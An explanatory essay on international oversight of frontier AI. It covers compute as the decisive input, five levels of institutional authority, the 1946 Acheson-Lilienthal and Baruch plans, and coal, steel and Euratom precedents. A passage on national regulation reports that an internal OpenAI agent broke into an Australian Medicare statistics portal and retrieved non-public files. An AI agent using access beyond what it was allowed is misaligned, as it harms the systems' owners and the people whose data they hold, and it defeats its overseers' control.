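# International oversight of frontier AI: binding control or an advisory role

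## The levels of authority and the inputs to frontier AI

International oversight of frontier AI means that a body answering to more than one state supervises the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Proposals for such a body differ most in how much power it would have, and two hypothetical bodies illustrate the extremes.

An international body with binding control might hold every large group of AI chips in the world. A company or government that wanted to train a new model would apply to it for computing time, and if the body refused, the training would not happen because nobody else would have the chips. An advisory body might have an office, some scientists and a publication schedule. It would test the models that developers chose to hand over and send its findings to governments, which could act on them or ignore them.

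An international body can have binding control only if there is a decisive input, meaning something that every builder of a dangerous model needs and that an authority can in practice withhold. An advisory body does not need one. How much authority an international body could have therefore depends partly on what goes into a frontier model and which of those inputs anyone could control.

### What goes into a model

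*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, such as text, images and computer code. Algorithms are the instructions that set how a model is structured and how it learns. Compute is computing power, which developers get from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that they own or rent in large data centres. Skilled staff are the fourth input, since people have to produce and use the other three.

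A model starts out as a very long list of numbers, its weights, with more or less arbitrary values. During training, the chips feed data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one (for a language model, the word that actually comes next) and shift the weights a little to shrink the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The finished model is the resulting file of weights. Running the model on new questions, known as inference, takes much less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training and a few for running a copy, although a service with millions of users needs a great many copies.

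Each addition or multiplication the chips perform on these numbers counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, which equals the number of chips times the operations each one actually performs per second (FLOP/s) times the length of the run in seconds. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed.

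A decisive input must be necessary, scarce, detectable, and possible for an authority to withhold. An input is necessary if no developer can do without it or replace it with something else. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute is important, then rate all the inputs, and the trained model itself, on properties close to the other three requirements. They add measurability, which matters because a rule usually needs to specify a number.

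| | Detectable | Can be withheld | Measurable | Supply in few hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute does best by a wide margin. The amount that developers used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the price-performance of chips took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which they would probably not have done if a cheaper substitute had been available. As for scarcity, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Barnett still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated in August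 2026. Leading clusters are also hard to hide, since one already drew dozens of megawatts in 2024. Whoever possesses a cluster can shut a user out, as a last resort by cutting the power.

Oversight based on compute has gaps. A determined state could put a data centre underground, and an observer who found the building still would not know what the chips inside were doing. The more serious weakness is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year on the estimates that Barnett collects. The newest systems may therefore continue to need large amounts of compute, while matching the newest systems of two years ago may not. If the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, compute will not remain the decisive input forever.

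The other inputs, data and algorithms, are harder to control. Much training data comes from public websites, and anyone can copy it. Algorithms spread just as easily once a paper is published; Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Finding new algorithms doesn't take much equipment either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 operations at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run, and Scher regards groups of chips that small as effectively undetectable. He also notes that many ideas that work in small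 experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need big clusters to prove an algorithm at the frontier.

Skilled staff are scarce. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to frontier development. But a state that tries to withhold these people soon comes into conflict with their freedom of movement and association. The leading companies are also working to automate the research, which would replace the scarce experts with software if they succeed.

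The trained model, which is the end product, is the hardest thing to control physically. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that even a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to other states. An authority that depends on physical control would therefore have to exercise it before training is complete.

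### Five levels of authority

At the lowest level, a body advises. It collects evidence, reports what experts agree on and perhaps recommends a course of action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for most proposals of this kind, does not even make recommendations. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), quotes the IPCC's mantra, "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

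A monitoring body has some right to gather information. For AI, it could receive developers' reports on their training runs, keep a register of chips or send inspectors into data centres. If it finds a problem, the member states decide how to respond.

Setting standards means writing down how developers should test and secure their models, or how governments should regulate developers. Standards need not be compulsory. Countries recognise the Codex Alimentarius Commission's international food code, for example, although no one can enforce it.

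Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it proceeds, whereas a standard lets it proceed but may hold it to account later. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed an agency that would approve every training run above a certain size. At present, such an agency would have trouble checking whether developers complied with its decisions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools such as metering built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, which are not yet reliable enough for governance.

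At the highest level of authority, the international body owns the decisive input or carries out the dangerous activity itself, and nobody else may do so. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. An AI counterpart is Miotti's Multilateral AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a global moratorium kept everyone else below a compute threshold.

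The five levels are not a single scale of legal force, because the drafters of a treaty can choose how binding to make the levels in the middle. Advice obliges nobody, and exclusive ownership obliges everyone except the owner to stay out, but drafters can decide whether monitoring and standards are voluntary or compulsory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of binding power without exclusive authority. It established a right to inspect any facility in any member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse, yet the inspectors do not own the chemicals or run the plants. Scher notes that no one has yet exercised this right, so the Convention is better evidence that states will sign such a clause than that they will honour it when doing so would harm their interests.

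A state with a large AI industry can accept compulsory inspection and still keep its data centres, its models and the income from them. If it accepts an exclusive owner, it hands over the means of making the next model and has to trust the owner to use them well. In exchange, the rule becomes simpler, because any large training run outside the body is a violation and inspectors don't need to work out what the run is for.

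The simpler rule still leaves the problem of finding violators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. They find that existing proposals focus on keeping controlled resources from escaping, and less on stopping others from acquiring chips or on finding undeclared ones. Ownership does not help much with undeclared chips, because a body with legal title to every known cluster could miss them just as an inspectorate could.

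At the other end of the range, a body without binding power can still have influence. LawAI gives the example of the Lysøen Declaration of 1998, which Canada and Norway started and which grew into a network of 11 committed states and several non-governmental organisations. It credits the network with an outsized influence on the ban on anti-personnel mines, the International Criminal Court and the Kimberley Process against conflict diamonds. Some of that credit looks generous, since states had begun signing the mine ban in December 1997, before the declaration. Even so, governments that could not compel anyone helped to bring about treaties that bind their parties.

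### Why a national regulator might not be enough

A single government could exercise any of the five levels of authority at home, usually more easily than it could negotiate with a hundred others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why national regulation may not be enough. First, AI products, accidents and misuse can all cross borders, so even a state with excellent rules is exposed to systems developed elsewhere. Second, AI could bring geopolitical advantage, which gives the states best placed to regulate it a motive not to do so.

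Australia faced the cross-border problem in 2026. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision of each step, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the email about a day and a half later.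 Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

The Australian government could not see into an American company's internal research, where the agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. But prompt notice would have met a large part of the government's complaint, and a national law can require that. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. An American regulator with access to OpenAI's systems might have caught the agent sooner. The incident is good evidence that the country that suffers the harm cannot supervise the developer alone,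 but it is weaker evidence for a new international body, because the developer's home state might do the job if it wanted to.

Competition may make a state unwilling to regulate frontier AI on its own. Barnett argues that a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, and it is unlikely to keep doing so unless it can verify that they are slowing down too. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also supports international rules as a backstop where governments are unable or unwilling to regulate. Some governments already accept the general idea. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Australia was among 22 countries that called for global oversight of AI on 21 September, days before it made the breach public.

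A new organisation is only one possible response. LawAI also lists domestic rules with effects abroad, such as export controls on chips, as well as applying existing international law and adapting existing organisations. Export controls can affect many countries while so few supply the chips, but they do little to restrain the countries that impose them.

### Where the proposed institutions fall

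Ho and colleagues divide international governance of AI into eight functions, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs, and group them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and compute for work on safety. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs are separate functions on the list, and in 2023 the only existing effort to control inputs that Ho and colleagues could name was the export controls on semiconductors, which a few governments run themselves.

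LawAI's survey is broader. It sorts the literature into seven models and covers 35 commonly cited examples from other fields, 24 others that writers on AI have mostly overlooked, and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Neither survey uses the five levels of authority, but most of their models can be matched to them.

| Level | Ho and colleagues | LawAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
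| Monitor | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if states agree to it | Enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilization and emergency response |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| License | Part of the "monitor compliance" function | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Own and operate exclusively | None | International joint research, in its monopoly form |

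Three models fit the levels of authority badly because they would give a body things to own or distribute but no authority over anyone else's work: the AI Safety Project, the Frontier AI Collaborative, and LawAI's seventh model, the distribution of benefits and access. The Collaborative could own frontier systems, but private companies could keep building theirs unless a rule prohibited it. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to the Collaborative's technology might still draw states into a regime with stricter rules, so a body with no power to command could still have something to bargain with.

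Monitoring alone varies widely in how intrusive it is. Ho and colleagues begin with self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change. They then describe organisations that check whether a state has adopted good regulations and sometimes whether it enforces them. They put the detection and inspection of large data centres at the intrusive end, and they expect agreement to become harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

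Exclusive control has few advocates in this literature. Besides MAGIC, LawAI describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey for a joint international project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, which Dewey admits may be politically intractable. The enforcement model is far more popular, often under the slogan of an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. LawAI complains that most proposals are vague about the attributes their institution would need, and proposals that share the slogan disagree a good deal. The review includes in this model an agency that would inspect systems and require audits, a registry of advanced chips, and a control agency that its own proposers call functionally equivalent to a world government.

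## The 1946 plan for sole ownership of atomic energy

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government had promised to seek international control of the technology behind them. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission that January to work out how, and the American delegate would need a proposal. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. The other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

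*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make the explosive part of a bomb. The report is best known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two chairmen. The group worked on it for more than seven weeks, at first expecting only to list some alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses. Instead they agreed unanimously on a single plan, which they offered as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build".

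### Why inspection would not be enough

The plan depended first on uranium being essential to atomic energy. Bombs and reactors both work by fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain such a reaction. Thorium, another heavy metal, can yield bomb material, but only for someone who already has a good deal of uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also understood from geologists that rich uranium ore formed only under very special conditions, which limited the area that anyone had to watch. They hoped only for a scheme that would stay valid for a decade or two.

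The plan's second premise was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235, the form of uranium that fissions most readily. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. A country needs the same ore and largely the same plants whether it wants electricity or weapons. A treaty that only outlawed the bomb would therefore let a government do nearly everything short of assembling one, and other countries would have to trust its promise to stop there.

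The consultants began with the obvious remedy, inspection, and tried to make it work. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors. Besides reading the meters, the inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also see industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Sooner or later somebody would accuse a government of bribing or obstructing the inspectors. Every visit would imply that the host might be lying, and a government that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start a secret programme.

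The consultants concluded that inspection could not be the only safeguard while nations made the dangerous materials themselves. They still considered it a vital part of any system, but they wanted to reduce how much inspectors had to establish. Much of this was a forecast about human behaviour, which they could not check against experience because no international atomic inspectorate yet existed.

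### Possession as the violation

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether. If the Authority alone may mine uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else's mine does not need to establish what the ore is for, because opening the mine is itself a violation, which the consultants called a "red light". The same goes for a reactor that anyone else builds, even if the builder says it is for generating electricity. Interfering with one of the Authority's own plants would be an even clearer signal.

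An inspector under an ordinary treaty has to show that a lawful activity serves an unlawful purpose, and a government can dispute that for months. Both this system and sole ownership require finding hidden mines, but the consultants thought existing knowledge of the world's ore deposits made the search manageable.

The consultants' second reason for ownership was competence. An agency that only policed would soon fall behind the people it was policing, since inspectors can't look for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on. Good scientists wouldn't want the job either. The consultants thought such an agency might attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads, while one working in a growing technical field could recruit as well as the airlines did. So the Authority would have to prospect for ore, run reactors and do research, including research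 on atomic explosives. Somebody had to know what was possible, and the consultants did not want to leave that to rival nations.

This would have made a body whose purpose was to prevent atomic war the only lawful centre of bomb research in the world. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* dealt with the risk mainly by proposing a charter that would spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. The Authority could not defend them, and any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But if a state seized the plants on its territory, the other powers would have similar plants on theirs. The seizing state would also need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, giving the others time to prepare. An organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise the Authority roughly as Congress supervises American agencies.

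In 1946 all the important plants were in the United States, so the plan needed a transition. The consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first, because everything else depended on it. They left most of the remaining timetable to negotiators, including the date on which the United States would stop making bombs. If the arrangement broke down partway through, the Americans would still have their facilities. The consultants expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separates the question of whether the controls would work from whether states would accept them, and it treats much of the order of the stages as affecting only acceptance.

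### The line between safe and dangerous

The plan limited the Authority's monopoly to dangerous activities. The consultants warned that a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under". People would resent its restrictions, public support would fade, and it would encourage some of the same deceit and suspicion that the consultants feared from inspection. They classed an activity as dangerous only if it helped to solve one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough fissionable material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if its operator could convert it to one of these uses with minor changes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contains the following lists.

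| Dangerous, for the Authority alone | Safe, open to nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology |
| Enriching uranium | Running small reactors on denatured fuel, for research and to make radioactive materials |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Running large power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
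| Research and development on atomic explosives | |

The large power reactors were the most doubtful entry on the safe list, and they were also how national and private enterprise could enter the power business. The consultants had in mind reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. Their fuel would come from the Authority's dangerous plants, which would generate about as much power as the safe ones. Even if all went well, the international Authority would produce about half of the world's atomic power.

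Most of the safe list depended on denaturing, which meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but would no longer make an effective bomb. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so nobody could separate them again by ordinary chemistry. The consultants acknowledged that someone with complex installations and considerable skill could undo the treatment, and they thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one large reactor into a small number of weapons. They also allowed that future discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs without further treatment, and gave this as an example of why the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

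According to *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), other scientists attacked denaturing as impractical soon after the plan became public. So did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, even though he was one of the five people who had signed the letter sending the plan to the Secretary of State. Zaidi and Dafoe call effective denaturing a highly speculative concept that history has not borne out, and they think people at the time could plausibly have foreseen this. In a footnote, they say it is not technically possible. The consultants had claimed only that denaturing would make building a bomb slower and harder, but a large part of their plan depended on it.

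Without denaturing, the tracers are still harmless, and the small reactors may be too, because they contain so little material. But the power reactors are dangerous. Either the Authority takes them over, which comes close to the total monopoly the consultants wanted to avoid, or nations run them under inspection, which the consultants had rejected as a sole safeguard. The plan was attractive partly because it let countries have much of the industry without the danger, but that depended on effective denaturing, which did not become available.

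### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be what he called a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote the plan. He presented the result, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

Baruch's main change was to add punishment. The consultants had designed a warning system and left other nations to respond, alone or together. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop any of the five permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message between Australian colleagues, lists the violations he proposed to punish. The first two were illegal possession or use of a bomb and illegal possession or separation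 of material suitable for one, so possession was still an offence in itself. The others were seizure of the Authority's plants, wilful interference with its work, and dangerous projects without a licence.

Baruch, however, weakened the proposal for sole ownership. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he gave private industry responsibility for mining and refining, and had the Authority own or manage only what was potentially dangerous to world security and inspect or license the rest. An unlicensed mine would still have been a warning sign. But at a licensed mine, inspectors would again have had to find out where the ore was going, the task the consultants had tried to eliminate.

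Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the survey having given up very little.

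The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own law. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance. Both would operate under the Security Council, where the veto still applied. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow did not expect acceptance and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

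The quarrel over the veto took up much of the following months and was probably not worth it. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, by war if necessary, and a veto could not stop them. A majority vote to punish the Soviet Union would also have achieved nothing unless some country was willing to fight it.

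### The vote of December 1946

Time counted 82 meetings over 28 weeks. On 20 December the Commission approved the American plan in principle by 10 votes to 0. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved* (1946) records that Poland abstained and that Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion.

The final vote came ten days later. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune in an article collected in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, gives the result as 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home the same day gives the same count. Zaidi and Dafoe also agree on the count but place the final vote in the Security Council. Both contemporary accounts place it in the Atomic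 Energy Commission, which then sent its report to the Council. The Soviet Union did have a veto in the Council, so its abstention amounted to a refusal.

The ten had endorsed something close to the consultants' design. The adopted report recommended that an international agency itself manage the crucial plants that produced nuclear fuel, and use inspection, accounting and licensing at other stages. It also noted that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter, which was roughly the critics' point about the veto.

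Kihss thought that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had in fact accepted that the inspectors' organisation could make everyday decisions by majority. The Australian cable suggests a wider gap, listing two further Soviet objections: the Commission's report did not place the control system under the Security Council and did not make prohibition of the bomb the first step. The two sides had disagreed on the second point since June.

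*The Manhattan Project*, a short history on the Atomic Archive website, says the American plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union opposed. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think that several obstacles prevented a deal and that removing one of them would probably not have been enough. The American armed forces had shrunk after the war, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Others valued the diplomatic pressure that the monopoly allowed, and few worried about an arms race that they expected to win. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspection on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that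 he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project.

Monitoring might also have remained a problem even with goodwill. The Soviet Union could not safely have allowed monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans, because it would have shown them where the Soviet facilities were, and so what to bomb.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, gives Baruch more of the blame. It describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the consultants' plan and says they rejected only his version, which Oppenheimer later called "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Baruch did make it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but the original plan probably would not have persuaded Stalin either, since it too let the United States keep its bombs until late in the transition and required access to Soviet territory. The University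 of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, portrays Stalin and his foreign minister as following the talks carefully without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable.

The United States proposed the plan although neither it nor the Soviet Union wanted an agreement very much. Zaidi and Dafoe explain this partly by the shock of the war and of Hiroshima, and by the prestige of the atomic scientists, which made a normally extreme idea respectable. But much of the support was cynical or at least shallow. The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in his department and away from Congress. Some officials expected the talks to fail and hoped that the Soviet Union would get the blame. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they believed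 that without an agreement the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946, on Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They warn that support from such allies can vanish quickly, but they do not conclude that advocates should avoid it, because it can be crucial. A government's official adoption of a plan is therefore weak evidence that it would carry the plan out.

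Policymaking was also muddled, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute much of this to secrecy. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about 7. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves, who controlled much of the information, usually said twenty, and his view prevailed. Baruch chose friends with little knowledge of atomic matters as his advisers. The consultants never explained what would happen to the existing bombs, probably deliberately, because some people wanted to destroy them and others wanted to give them to the United Nations.

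Zaidi and Dafoe think that better procedure would not have saved the talks, and that success would have required a radically different situation, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, rough military parity between the two powers, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against reading too much into the outcome. This is a single case, and one large shock to the decisions could have changed how it ended, so they advise learning from how people formed beliefs and made choices. This is in slight tension with the claim that the failure was overdetermined, but the two are compatible if only a shock as large as Stalin dying in 1945, a hypothetical considered by one historian they cite, could have changed the result. Either way, the collapse in 1946 does not prove that states will always refuse an exclusive owner. Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between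 nuclear technology and AI, including the leading role of private companies in AI.

### Which premises failed and which nobody tested

Denaturing failed, and the belief that an authority could control uranium through its mines also proved wrong. The consultants had said only that rich deposits were rare, not uranium itself, but Summerscales reports that by the 1950s ore had proved too plentiful for control of the mines to work. The United States had already partly tested this belief by buying up ore through the Combined Development Trust, which Groves claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. The Soviet Union had a bomb less than four years later. An international owner with a right of entry to Soviet territory might have done better than a rival government without one. Still, most American intelligence officers and military planners did not see the Soviet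 test coming, which counts against the assumption that a large undeclared programme would be easy to find.

The more basic claim, that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, held up well. The consultants did not expect anyone to reproduce fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Uranium still remained indispensable, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

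The plan's case against inspection was not tested in 1946 because no government accepted either inspection or international ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants without owning them, and its record is better evidence on whether inspection works than anything from the Baruch talks. The red-light rule has not been tested either. Nobody knows whether other governments would have acted on the discovery of an illegal mine or argued about it, as they argue about purposes. It is also unclear whether the Authority would have attracted the best scientists, and whether spreading plants across several countries would have deterred a seizure or only given more states something to seize.

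The consultants had left the question of acceptance to negotiators, and the plan broke down over it. The problem went beyond timing, because they expected rivalry to subside once an organisation acting for all nations controlled dangerous work, which assumes that states would see the organisation that way. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling body would in reality probably be American. If he was right, states would have competed over the running of the Authority instead of over mines, and the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted there, as it was in the December vote.

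## Bodies that have held binding power over coal, steel, nuclear fuel, narcotics and seabed minerals

States have given four organisations binding power over materials that matter to them, and two of the treaties take the material out of national ownership. No government has given an international body the monopoly that the consultants designed in 1946.

### Quotas for coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community began in 1952 with six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. According to the encyclopedia entry *European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC)*, they agreed to renounce part of their sovereignty and place their coal and steel production under a supranational authority. This High Authority had nine members, who could not take instructions from any government. Its decisions bound companies directly, without any national parliament having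 to act first, although it owned no mines or steelworks.

The High Authority mostly worked indirectly, by cooperating with governments and influencing prices and trade. *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty*, a summary of the treaty, also lists stronger powers. In a shortage, the High Authority could decide which users had priority, share out supplies and set export levels. In a crisis it could fix minimum or maximum prices, and when demand fell it could limit production.

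Article 58 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, reproduced on EUR-Lex, allowed the High Authority to limit production. The High Authority first had to conclude that falling demand had caused a "manifest crisis" and that milder measures would not be enough. It then had to consult a committee of producers, workers and users, and get the assent of the Council, made up of member states' ministers, before it could give each company a quota. A company that exceeded its quota faced a fine of up to the value of the excess tonnage. The High Authority could also charge a levy on output above a set level and use the money to help companies whose production had fallen behind keep their workers. Quotas were easier to end, because if the High Authority proposed ending them, they ended unless every government voted to keep them.

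The High Authority tried to use this power in 1959. Cheap oil and imported American coal had cut into the market for European coal, and unsold stocks were piling up at the mines. According to documents collected by CVCE, an archive on European integration, the Council refused in May to let the High Authority declare a manifest crisis. On 14 May, after the refusal, the West German representative proposed his own measures to support the Belgian coal industry. Governments apparently preferred to deal with the crisis themselves rather than let the High Authority do it.

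In 1980 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers in 1967, used the same article successfully. Demand for steel had been weak since the mid-1970s, and a voluntary agreement among the large producers to limit output had just collapsed. The Commission asked for the Council's assent and got it once West Germany dropped its opposition. Commission Decision 2794/80 introduced compulsory quotas on 31 October, and they lasted in some form until 1988. The Commission fined companies that exceeded their quotas, including the German steelmaker Klöckner, which challenged its fines in the European Court of Justice.

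The legal power was the same in both years, so the difference must come from what governments and companies wanted. By 1980 many steel producers were losing money and could not rely on each other to cut production. A rule that bound all of them could raise prices and leave most of them better off. Compute quotas would probably meet more resistance, because AI developers want more chips and a limit would help an established company only if it restricted competitors more than it restricted that company.

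### Nuclear fuel that the Community owns

The same six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which started work in 1958. Of the arrangements now in force, its treaty comes closest to the ownership that the Acheson-Lilienthal group wanted. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, "the property of the Community". This category excludes natural uranium, including the ore.

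Article 87 gives most of the benefit of ownership to the users. A state, person or company that has properly acquired the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the rules on safeguards, health and safety, and to the rights of the Euratom Supply Agency. An electricity company can therefore use up enriched uranium in its reactor and sell the power. Under Article 89 it also takes any gain or loss in the fuel's value. Community ownership covers only material subject to Euratom's safeguards, and Article 84 exempts material meant for defence, so the plutonium in French warheads has never belonged to the Community.

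An owner normally has the right to use a thing, to stop others from using it, to sell it and to profit from it. For international control, the important right is to stop others from using it. A body's ownership is nominal if it holds the title but cannot refuse the material to someone who wants it, because others decide what happens to it. Euratom's ownership is close to nominal. When Britain finished leaving Euratom at the end of 2020, the withdrawal agreement passed the title to fissile material in Britain to the people and companies that already had the right to use it, and the material did not have to move.

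The Supply Agency has more useful powers under Article 52, which gives it an option to buy ores and nuclear fuel produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside it. The drafters were preparing for scarcity. Users would report what they needed and producers what they could offer, and the Agency would match them, sharing out supplies in proportion to orders if there was not enough. The Commission supervises the Agency and can veto its decisions. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and since 1960 the Agency has let buyers and sellers negotiate directly and send it the contract to sign.

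The Agency's signature is legally required, and the Agency can set conditions before it signs. France argued that the supply chapter had lapsed in 1965 because the Council had not confirmed it, and made contracts without the Agency until the Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971. In 1994 the Agency agreed to sign a uranium contract for a German power company, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, only if the uranium did not come from the former Soviet Union, because it wanted to limit dependence on that region. The European courts upheld its decision. The Agency can influence where fuel comes from, though it has not tried to decide who may run a reactor.

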